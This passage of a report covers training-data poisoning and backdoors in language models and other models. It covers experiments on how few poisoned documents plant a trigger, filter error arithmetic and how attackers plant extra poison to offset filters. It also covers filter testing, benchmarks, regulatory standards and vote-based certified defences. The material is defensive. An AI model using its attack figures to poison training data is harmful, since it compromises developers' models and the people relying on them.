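Provenance for model-written text has to include which model wrote it and what instructions that model had. Rejecting text from models related to the one being trained would block ordinary subliminal learning, but not Phantom Transfer, which works between unrelated models. A stronger measure is to keep a supplier's questions and generate new answers with a model and instructions that the developer controls. The Phantom Transfer study produced its clean comparison data in nearly this way, and attack success rates with that data were under 1%. However, the developer loses the supplier's answers, which may be what it was paying for.

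Audits after training remain useful because they do not depend on finding the records responsible. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes several newer methods, including training a model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning and training a model to answer questions about a model's internal state. Anthropic has also released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted hidden behaviours, so that researchers can measure how many of these behaviours an audit finds.

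## How accurate a filter must be, and how to test it

Some poison will probably get past any check, so a developer needs to know how much a model can tolerate. The best evidence, including the figure of 250 documents, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions published in October 2025.

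### The experiment behind the 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data for each of these eight set-ups, and ran every combination three times.

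The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The test measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's continuations. Perplexity rises as text gets harder to predict, and an increase of 50 means visibly garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text in their training data.

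Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 1,000 to 100,000 records to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimated that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned records at all three dataset sizes they tried.

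The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For a given behaviour and training method, the number stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data grew.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, a language-switching backdoor faded slowly. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean records afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the rate to below 30%, but those examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know what that behaviour was.

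The design leaves several questions open. The researchers did not train the 72 models further into chatbots, although the similar gibberish backdoor that Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted survived that training. They tested simple behaviours, and a complicated one may need more examples. They also put their documents straight into the training data without passing them through a filter, and long runs of random tokens are among the easiest text to filter out.

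### When the share matters

Other attacks, such as Phantom Transfer, depend more on the poisoned share of the data. In homeopathic learning, both the number of poisoned records and the mixture matter. When Clarke and colleagues cut the poisoned bird names from 600 to 100 without changing the total number of records, the share of 19th-century answers from a small Gemma model fell from 77.3% to 7.7%.

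The slanted company comparisons tested by Graf and colleagues fall in between. Before fine-tuning, about 260,000 poisoned tokens shifted their smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 shifted a model eleven times larger by 11.1 points, although poison made up only a tenth as large a share of its training data. But 600,000 tokens shifted a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the largest model by only 11.2. The number of poisoned tokens therefore explains much of the effect, but not all.

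For poison that makes a model worse in general, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

relative increase in perplexity on clean text ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. They prove that a should normally be 2 when training is smooth and ends at the best model for the clean data. The loss is flat around that point, so a shift in the parameters proportional to ε raises the loss in proportion to ε². Their language models did not follow this rule, and the measured exponents were not whole numbers.

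Halder and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme records carry much of the information. A training method that limits the influence of such records lets in less poison but loses information. In one version of the model, a is 1 when data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce relative to the number of parameters. Removing nine tenths of the poison then cuts the damage tenfold when data is plentiful, but only about threefold when it is scarce. These results concern ordinary language quality, not backdoors.

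The two patterns call for different defences:

| What the developer does | If the number of poisoned records decides | If their share decides |
|---|---|---|
| Adds clean data | Almost no effect | The attack weakens |
| Removes clean records by mistake | Almost no effect | The attack strengthens |
| Removes half the poison | Little effect unless too few records remain | The attack weakens |

Homeopathic learning is an exception to the first row, because clean data can strengthen it. A developer can't know which kind of attack to expect, but limiting the number of records from any one source and their share of the mixture helps against both kinds.

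### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. That would be a good result for most of the detectors described earlier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | about 248 | 2 or 3 |
| Clean documents | about 10 million | about 990 million |

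Only one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in four million.

The attack also can't be detected from the number of flags, because it adds only about 245. A clean corpus of this size would produce about 10 million flags, give or take 3,000 by chance.

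Deleting every flagged document may be sensible even if the filter's precision is low. Ordinary quality filters discard most of a web crawl, so losing another 1% does little harm if the losses are spread evenly. Low precision matters more when the developer wants to investigate the flagged documents, report an attack or cut off a supplier.

A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the flagged set to about 245 poisoned and 100,000 clean documents if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but they seldom are. Most detectors rate a clean page in a rare dialect or on an obscure subject as unusual, so both are likely to flag it.

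### How an attacker makes up for a filter

If a filter has a retention rate r, an attacker who needs n surviving records can plant n/r of them. For 250 survivors:

| Poison the filter catches | Retention rate | Records to plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 250 |
| 90% | 10% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 1% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 250,000 |

By the same formula, if an attacker could plant at most M records, the developer needs to keep the retention rate below n/M. The developer can estimate n through retraining experiments, while M depends on who can write to each source and how much they can write.

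The table assumes that each poisoned record has an independent chance of getting through. But a filter with a 1% retention rate may instead miss one kind of poison completely and catch 99 others. An attacker who finds the missed kind needs only 250 records, and planting more of the other kinds achieves nothing.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the same reasoning to argue that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. Their estimate has four steps:

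1. A backdoor needs 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens.
2. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens.
3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, reads 100 trillion tokens.
4. The planted text is therefore about 0.00029% of the training data.

The arithmetic is correct. At a 99% catch rate, the share would be 0.000029%. The document length is below the average of 1,680 tokens that Souly and colleagues report, and using their average would raise the 99.9% figure to 0.00042%.

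The assumptions are less secure. The estimate applies the 250-document result to a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues trained. It also assumes that the backdoor survives later training, that the filter's decisions are independent, and that the filter never removes clean data. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that real filters would also discard a significant amount of harmless text.

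The attack is also harder than the tiny share suggests, because the attacker would have to get 250,000 documents into the collection before filtering. About 0.13% of web comments survive the ordinary pipeline, so an attacker who used comments would have to try about 190,000 pages without a further filter, and about 190 million with one that caught 99.9%. Someone who generates whole websites could supply 250,000 pages much more easily, though checks on new domains might catch them. A filter that reliably caught 99.9% would be a serious obstacle to some attackers, but it is much harder to show that a filter is this accurate against an attack its builders have never seen.

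### Testing a filter

To test a filter, the testers plant several kinds of poison in a copy of the real data. These should include a backdoor with an odd trigger, poisoned records with correct labels, and a slant without any trigger. The testers list every planted record in a separate file so they can count how many survive the filter and keep them all out of the real training run. Showing that a filter misses very little requires many planted records. For example, to show with 95% confidence that it keeps less than 0.1% of one kind of poison, the testers have to plant about 3,000 records of that kind and see none survive.

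The people who build the filter should not see some of these kinds until the test. Otherwise they may tune the filter to the examples and learn nothing about how it handles other attacks. They should also set the threshold in advance on separate data. Draganov and colleagues, for example, adjusted one version of their word-frequency filter to flag 5% of records in Dolly, a different public dataset. They confirmed that some of their defences stopped older attacks, which makes it less likely that the failures against Phantom Transfer came from faulty software.

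Other testers should attack the filter with full knowledge of how it works. Attackers could realistically have this knowledge when the dataset is open, because developers of open datasets publish their filtering tools. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving testers every advantage in the first round and taking advantages away in later ones, to find out how much protection is enough. They recommend running these tests on a replica of the training system, because an attack on a real run could ruin an expensive model. Once a filter is in use, the developer can keep feeding it a few known bad records. If these begin to pass, someone may have tampered with the filter.

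The testers then retrain a model on the filtered data, because detection rates alone don't show whether the attack still works. They need to train on the full mixture, since clean data can activate poison. When Clarke and colleagues added 9,000 clean pictures of digits to 500 poisoned ones, the attack success rate on a small classifier rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. The test should also include later training stages, since these can weaken a backdoor.

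Testers need to run the same behavioural tests on an unpoisoned model for comparison. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a public set of backdoor tests, reports that after one attack, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model complied with 89.8% of harmful requests containing a trigger, but the original model had already complied with 83.2%. The same type of attack raised the rate for a Llama 2 model from 15.8% to 90.9%, so nearly equal success rates can reflect very different effects.

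Testers can ask the model further questions to find out what it has learned. Souly and colleagues tried phrases similar to the trigger to see whether only the exact trigger activated the backdoor. Draganov and colleagues also asked models for their least favourite president or country, to check whether training had merely made them name the target more often.

Random removal gives the filter something to beat. Here is an invented result for a filter that removes 5% of clean records:

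| | No filter | Random removal of 5% | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known backdoor, poison retained | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Known backdoor, attack success | 90% | 89% | 3% |
| Unseen kind, poison retained | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Unseen kind, attack success | 85% | 86% | 84% |
| Adaptive attack, poison retained | 100% | 95% | 94% |
| Adaptive attack, attack success | 70% | 68% | 71% |

The filter works against the known backdoor. It removes 40% of the unseen poison, but this does not change how the model behaves. The filter is hardly better than chance against the adaptive attack. Differences of one or two points mean little without repeated training runs.

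The testers should also report how much clean data the filter removes from each source and language. A filter with a 2% false positive rate could be removing 1% of 98,000 clean English records and half of 2,000 clean Welsh ones. Exempting Welsh from filtering would also be risky. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to saturate the text available in a less common language.

### What averages hide

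A filter's worst retention rate across attacks is more useful than its average, which can make the filter look safer than it is. If a filter stops nine kinds of poison completely and misses all of the tenth, its average retention rate is 10%, but an attacker who knows this will use the tenth kind.

Averages over inputs also hide how much an attack's success varies. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make an image classifier mislabel 100 specific pictures of planes. They tried to get each picture labeled as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes, which gave 900 attacks, and repeated each one eight times with 1% of the training data poisoned. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

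A developer can estimate which inputs are most at risk without running any attack. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded, after each of 40 passes through the training data, whether each model classified a picture correctly. Pictures that the models often got wrong during training were easier to attack. Among planes, attacks succeeded 93.8% of the time on the 50 pictures that the models classified correctly least often, compared with 47.3% on the 50 they classified correctly most often.

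The difference can nearly disappear when an attack is strong. For pictures of dogs, attack success rates were 98.8% and 96.3% with 1% poison, but 66.2% and 26.3% with 0.1%. So a filter that removes nine tenths of the poison might protect most dog pictures but leave the uncertain ones exposed. The score is a rough guide, and it failed to predict risk on a larger dataset with 200 classes, where the models had few examples of each class. On 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes, its correlation with attack success was only −0.14 for the main attack.

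The success of poisoning also varies in language models. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary records and 10 poisoned ones meant to teach them to mention a chosen year, animal, place or name when writing poems. The attack worked 38.8% of the time on average, but 91.5% for the most vulnerable combination of model and poison. For all but one model, the success rate exceeded 70% in that model's most vulnerable configuration. What the attacker planted mattered more than the size of the model, so a developer who tested only one version of the attack could easily conclude that the risk was low.

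### What public benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks save developers from inventing every attack themselves. The BackdoorLLM benchmark covers eight attacks, seven scenarios, six model architectures and seven defences. Li, Huang and colleagues ran more than 200 experiments with it and found existing defences largely ineffective. Only five of its eight attacks poison training data. The other three edit a model's parameters, alter its internal states or tamper with the reasoning examples in its prompt.

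PoisonBench (Fu et al., 2024) covers poisoning during preference training. Souly and colleagues reviewed it along with other studies of later training stages, and point out that none examined how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Many reported only the poisoned share, which makes it hard to work out how many records an attacker would need.

Sun and colleagues add that both benchmarks rely on explicit triggers and don't check whether the planted behaviour leaks into unrelated tasks. BackdoorLLM does partly check for leakage by measuring how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. PoisonForge goes further by testing attacks that need no trigger and apply to one kind of task. On other tasks, its poisoned models mentioned the planted word in only 0.47% of answers, and their scores on standard tests changed by about one point on average.

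All three benchmarks cover either finished models or training that comes after pretraining. A developer who filters web text for pretraining still has to test the filter on its own sources, including their languages and their usual amount of odd but unpoisoned text.

### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold removes more poison but also more clean data, which costs money to replace. Suppose a developer has paid $10 each for 100,000 clean fine-tuning records, and an attacker could add at most 1,000 poisoned ones. The developer estimates that such an attack has a 5% chance of happening and that releasing a compromised model would cost $5 million. Without a filter, the expected loss is 5% of $5 million, or $250,000.

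The table shows the harm from lost records plus the expected harm from an attack. In one column, the attack works fully if at least 100 poisoned records remain and otherwise fails. In the other, the damage is proportional to the share of records that are poisoned.

| Threshold | Clean records lost | Poisoned records left | Total cost if 100 records are enough | Total cost if damage follows share |
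|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Loose | 500 | 400 | $255,000 | $106,000 |
| Medium | 2,000 | 150 | $270,000 | $59,000 |
| Strict | 10,000 | 40 | $100,000 | $111,000 |
| Very strict | 30,000 | 20 | $300,000 | $307,000 |

If 100 poisoned records are enough for the attack to succeed, the strict threshold is best, and the loose and medium thresholds are worse than no filter because they discard good data without stopping the attack. If the damage is proportional to the share of poisoned records, the medium threshold is best, because most of the benefit comes from removing the poison that is easiest to detect. A real attack would probably fall between these cases, since its success rises gradually as more poisoned records remain.

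The best choice also depends on guesses about the attacker. If the chance of an attack were 1%, the expected loss without a filter would be $50,000. Filtering would then no longer be worth its cost in the first case, and the loose threshold would be cheapest in the second. If the attacker could plant 5,000 records, even the very strict threshold would leave 100 of them, enough to create the backdoor. Limiting each contractor to 1,000 records would then protect the model better than any threshold in the table.

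Pricing every clean record at $10 assumes that all of them are equally easy to replace. If the strict threshold removed most of the Welsh records and the developer could not find more, losing each one would cost far more than $10. The developer could set a separate threshold for Welsh and have people review the flagged records, which is feasible for a few hundred records but not for ten million.

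## What can be certified about a dataset

A developer who has filtered a dataset may still have to convince others, such as a regulator or a hospital buying the model, that the data is fit for training. They can't repeat all the tests, so they may ask for a certificate. The certificate could confirm that the developer followed a set procedure, or that inspectors checked a sample and found few faults. It could also guarantee that a trained model would give the same answer if a stated number of records had been left out of its training data. This guarantee is the hardest to get, but it is the only one of the three that directly addresses the effect of poisoning on a model.

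### Certifying the process

The ISO/IEC 5259 series contains the main international standards for data quality in machine learning. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), gives measurable characteristics, such as accuracy, that organisations can use to assess and report on their data. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and inspection companies such as SGS (*ISO/IEC 5259-3 Certification*) sell certificates of compliance with it. Compliance with the series is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

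Each organisation chooses the quality measures that suit its needs. AI Standards Hub's summary of the draft of Part 2 names a separate technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, as the document that deals with data poisoning. A company could therefore meet Part 3's data management requirements, earn the certificate, and still have 250 poisoned documents in its dataset.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its rules on training data do not apply yet. Article 10 will require developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to use data that is relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. Article 15 will require them, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning.

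In 2026 the European Union postponed both articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the law classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. They will not apply to most systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly. Some developers will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by satisfying the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products.

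Neither article contains a number. Developers and assessors have to decide for themselves what "where appropriate" means, at least until European standards bodies write the more detailed standards that the Commission must now request. The two articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not directly govern the pretraining data of a general-purpose chatbot.

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's 2025 report on attacks against machine learning classifies kinds of poisoning and describes defences, but sets no requirements. *AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The intelligence agency NSA wrote it with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide.

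The guidance builds on hashes and source records. Under it, a company should check as far as it can that a dataset contains nothing malicious or inaccurate before taking it in, and then sign it digitally. Anyone who later changes a record should sign the new version, and the database should keep the old one where feasible. Companies should also strongly consider asking suppliers to formally certify that their datasets contain no "known compromised data".

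A certificate that a dataset contains no known poison is weak, because a supplier who has never looked for poison can sign it honestly, as can one whose detector missed the attack. A buyer would learn more from a certificate that listed the dataset's hash, the tests the supplier ran on that version, and the retention rate for each kind of planted poison.

Cryptography can make claims about a process harder to fake. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes trusted computers, which can certify that a particular program produced a particular output from a particular input. A supplier could use one to prove that it ran a stated filter on a dataset and delivered exactly what the filter left. This would not prove that the filter can recognise poison, just as a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a certain website but not that it is raining.

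### What a sample of 4,000 can show

China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets pass rates for two checks on training data. In the first, people inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must pass. In the second, software with keyword lists and classifiers checks at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

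The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps both figures but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video. The figures now appear in an appendix of reference methods.

Under China's generative AI safety standards, an item fails if it contains any listed risk, such as incitement to subversion, discrimination, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy. Developers must also reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) connects the standards with official concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The list includes false and harmful information, so an inspector might reject a dangerous medical claim. But none of the limits addresses poisoning specifically, and a page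 that slants a comparison of two printers would probably pass.

The 2024 document supports China's binding rules on generative AI. Companies submit their assessments when they register a service, and may do the assessments themselves. The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but the vendor Tech Jack Solutions says it becomes binding in practice when regulators cite it in enforcement measures. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how closely companies will follow such standards as they rush to release new models.

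The 2025 standard also requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors. Assessors check this by reading the developer's technical plans and its records of past inspections. They do not have to test the model, so this part of the assessment certifies only the developer's inspection process.

Random samples are good at measuring common faults. If 5% of a large collection were faulty, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 faulty items. The rule permits 160, and the collection would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Poison is much rarer. If a dataset of N records contains p poisoned ones and inspectors pick n at random, the chance that they pick at least one poisoned record is about

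1 − (1 − n/N)^p

This table applies the formula to three datasets. The last row uses Souly and colleagues' estimate of how much poisoned data a fine-tuning attack needs to reach an 80% success rate.

| Dataset | Poisoned records | Chance that 4,000 random records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion web documents | 250 | 0.1% | 11.9 million |
| 1 million documents | 250 | 63% | 11,900 |
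| 100,000 fine-tuning records | 34 | 75% | 8,400 |

Reading 11.9 million documents at one minute each would take about 200,000 hours, or a year's work for 100 people. Reading 8,400 fine-tuning records would take 140 hours. Sampling is therefore a realistic check on a contractor's delivery but not on a web crawl.

A clean sample can't prove that a dataset contains no poison. If inspectors find nothing wrong in 4,000 random items, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 4,000, or 0.075%, of all items are faulty. In a dataset of a billion documents, that limit still allows about 750,000 poisoned ones.

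China's software check covers far more data. In a dataset of a billion documents, a 10% sample would almost certainly include some of the 250 poisoned ones, and about 25 on average. But the software checks for the listed risks, not for poison. Even if it flagged all 25, they would hardly affect the result, because the 98% pass rate allows two million failures in a sample of 100 million. A search for rare poison would need a different rule, such that a single confirmed case starts an investigation of its source.

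All these figures assume that inspectors recognise every poisoned record they see. Zeng and colleagues' inspectors found only about 14% of subtly altered pictures. At that rate, a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document in the billion requires a sample of about 85 million instead of 11.9 million. The records in Phantom Transfer look harmless one at a time, so a sample of any size may fail to reveal them.

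Inspectors can save effort by checking a random sample from each source. If a quarter of a vendor's 1,000 records are poisoned, a random sample of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned record. Sampling 11 pages from each of a million websites would mean reading 11 million pages, so the developer has to pick the websites that most need checking, such as those on recently sold domains.

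### Guaranteeing an answer by vote

A developer can also accept that some poison will remain and limit how much it can change. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a way to do this for classifiers:

1. A hash function assigns each record to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding other records can't move it. For pictures, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values, divided it by k and took the remainder as the group number.
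2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. Every model classifies each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. The developer uses the vote count to calculate how many changes to the training data the answer is certain to survive.

Adding or removing one record changes one group, so it affects one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. The answer therefore can't change if the number of records added or removed is no larger than

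certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

Here are three invented votes by 250 models, in which "dog" wins ties:

| Votes for "dog" | Votes for "cat" | Votes for other classes | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0 | 125 |
| 140 | 90 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 95 | 55 | 2 |

In the middle row, 25 poisoned records could at worst produce a tie at 115 votes each, and "dog" would win the tie. If "cat" won ties, the certificate would be 24. Altering an existing record counts as two changes because it removes the old version and adds a new one.

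The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned records look like, so an attacker gains nothing by making them resemble clean ones. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and the whole training procedure. Training must be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the records in each group and fixed the randomness in training.

A certificate of 25 means that if at most 25 records came from an attacker, the answer is the same as it would have been without them. It does not mean that the data is clean or the answer correct, and a unanimous vote for the wrong class would still get the highest possible certificate.

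*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors. The developer can calculate a certificate for each input as it arrives, including one that contains a trigger. If the certificate is larger than the number of poisoned records, the poison cannot have changed the answer. The trigger could still cause a mistake if it would also cause one in models trained on clean data.

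### What the guarantee costs

Every model sees only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Models | Records per model | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
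| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |

The median certificate is the number of changes at which half of the test pictures are still correctly classified and certified. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the models' vote was right on less than half of the test pictures, so no median exists.

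Training more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is half the number of models, but each model learns from fewer records. The extra models helped slightly on digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples. On the other two datasets, the models became so inaccurate that the votes were closer and the certificates smaller.

The best CIFAR-10 result certifies half of the test pictures against nine added or removed records, or 0.018% of the training data. The backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10 described earlier used at least 150 poisoned pictures. Accuracy was also lower, at about 70%, compared with about 95% for an ordinary model in Lu and colleagues' experiments, though the two studies used different network designs.

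Training required modest computation. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and training 250 took about 145 minutes. The larger, continuing computational burden is running every input through every model.

Splitting the data probably hurts rare groups most. If a children's hospital contributes 500 records and the developer trains 250 models, each model trains on about two of those records. The models may then be too unreliable for children to produce a large certificate, or even a correct answer.

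The guarantee becomes much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the pictures but only its own group's labels. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its median certificate was 392 changed labels. It would suit a hospital that takes its own scans and pays a contractor to label them. It offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

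*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refined the method by using each record to train several models in a planned pattern, which yields stronger guarantees than using each record only once. Other variants train models on random samples and give guarantees that hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

The voting itself may have little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean records to learn, a dataset of N records can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, whatever the method. If a task takes 1,000 clean records, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate around 50 poisoned ones, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn as efficiently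 as possible. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples. The results for changed labels fit this idea, since models that had already learned from all the pictures needed few labels.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) proposes removing records whose gradients become isolated during training. In one test with a model trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisoned records were responsible for the attack's success, and these tended to become isolated. The method greatly reduced the success of several attacks, but its proof shows that training on the remaining records proceeds much as it would on the full data. This assures a buyer that the filter does little damage, not that the model tolerates a given number of poisoned records. Other guarantees, such as the one by Konstantinov and colleagues, cover only average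 accuracy.

### Why language models are harder to certify

A chatbot would need an impractical number of models. To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models even if they always agreed, and 834 if the typical vote split 80% to 20%. If 10 trillion training tokens were divided among 834 models, each would train on about 12 billion, enough for roughly 600 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have 834 models the size of the smallest that Souly and colleagues trained, instead of one very large model, and would have to run all of them on every question.

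Voting also requires answers that match. Classifiers choose from a short list, but two unpoisoned language models may answer the same question correctly in different words. The models could instead vote on each token, but the whole answer would then be guaranteed to withstand only as many changes to the dataset as its most closely contested token. If 101 of 250 models vote for "large" and 100 vote for "big", the certificate for the entire answer is zero, even though the choice between those words hardly matters to the reader.

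The method is better suited to narrow decisions by a language model, such as whether an email is spam. A developer could split the fine-tuning records into 50 groups, fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each group, and let the copies vote. But the certificate would cover only the fine-tuning data, because all the copies would share the same pretraining, and a backdoor planted during pretraining could control every vote.

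A developer with many sources could put each source entirely in one group. By the same argument, a corrupt source could then change only one vote, however many records it supplied, and the certificate would hold for a number of corrupt sources instead of a number of corrupt records. Levine and Feizi did not test this. Groups made from different sources would differ more than groups of randomly assigned records, so their models might agree less. Attackers could still gain votes by registering extra domains.

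### When poison turns up later

Developers may discover poison after certifying a dataset and releasing a model. The process certificate may still be accurate, since the developer followed the procedure, but it doesn't help repair the model. A certificate based on votes is more useful. If investigators find five poisoned records, the developer can identify the models trained on them, ignore those models' votes and check which past answers would change. The developer can then repair the system exactly by retraining only those models without the poisoned records.

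How much retraining this avoids depends on how the poisoned records are distributed. If 250 poisoned records fell at random into 250 groups, they would reach about 158 groups on average, and the developer would have to retrain most of the models. If all the records came from one source and the developer had kept that source in one group, the developer would have to retrain only one model.

Most developers have only one model, and retraining it can be extremely expensive. Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid that expense. Exact unlearning produces the same result as retraining without the unwanted records. Approximate methods adjust the finished model, for example by training it to fit those records less well, in the hope that it will behave as if it had never been trained on them.

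Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical approximate unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, using attacks on overall accuracy, attacks on chosen inputs, and a new attack based on random noise. The methods failed to remove the effects of poisoning across these types of attack, even with a relatively large computing budget. They see some promise in unlearning but conclude that it currently offers limited benefit over retraining. They also warn that narrow tests can create false confidence in methods without a provable guarantee.

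China's 2025 standard nevertheless lists unlearning and fine-tuning among the ways to deal with a backdoor. Fine-tuning is also unreliable, since several of the backdoors planted during pretraining survived it in earlier experiments. A developer who uses either method has to test whether the behaviour has gone, which is difficult if nobody knows the trigger.

Retraining without the suspect source removes everything the model learned from it directly. The amount of work depends on when the source entered training:

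| Where the poison entered | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, spread throughout | All training |
| Pretraining, in data added late | Everything after the last saved copy of the model that predates the source |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and all later stages |
| One group in a voting system | One model |

Removing the whole source is safer than removing only the records a detector flagged, because the same attacker may have written others that look normal. It also discards the source's legitimate records, which may be acceptable for a contractor who supplied a few thousand answers. Removing all of Wikipedia over a few bad edits would be disproportionate, and the developer would do better to remove the affected articles or replace them with earlier versions.

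Either choice requires a record of where each item came from. A companion Chinese standard requires developers to attach source information, such as web addresses and dataset names, to training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. Without it, a developer who finds one poisoned record can only search for similar ones, and a careful attacker will have made the poisoned records differ from each other.

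The NSA and its partners warn that compromised data can affect any model built on one that was trained on it. A developer who retrains one model therefore also has to trace its fine-tuned versions and any training text it generated for other models. Removing a source also changes the data mixture, which could activate other poison, so the developer has to repeat the behavioural tests on the new model.
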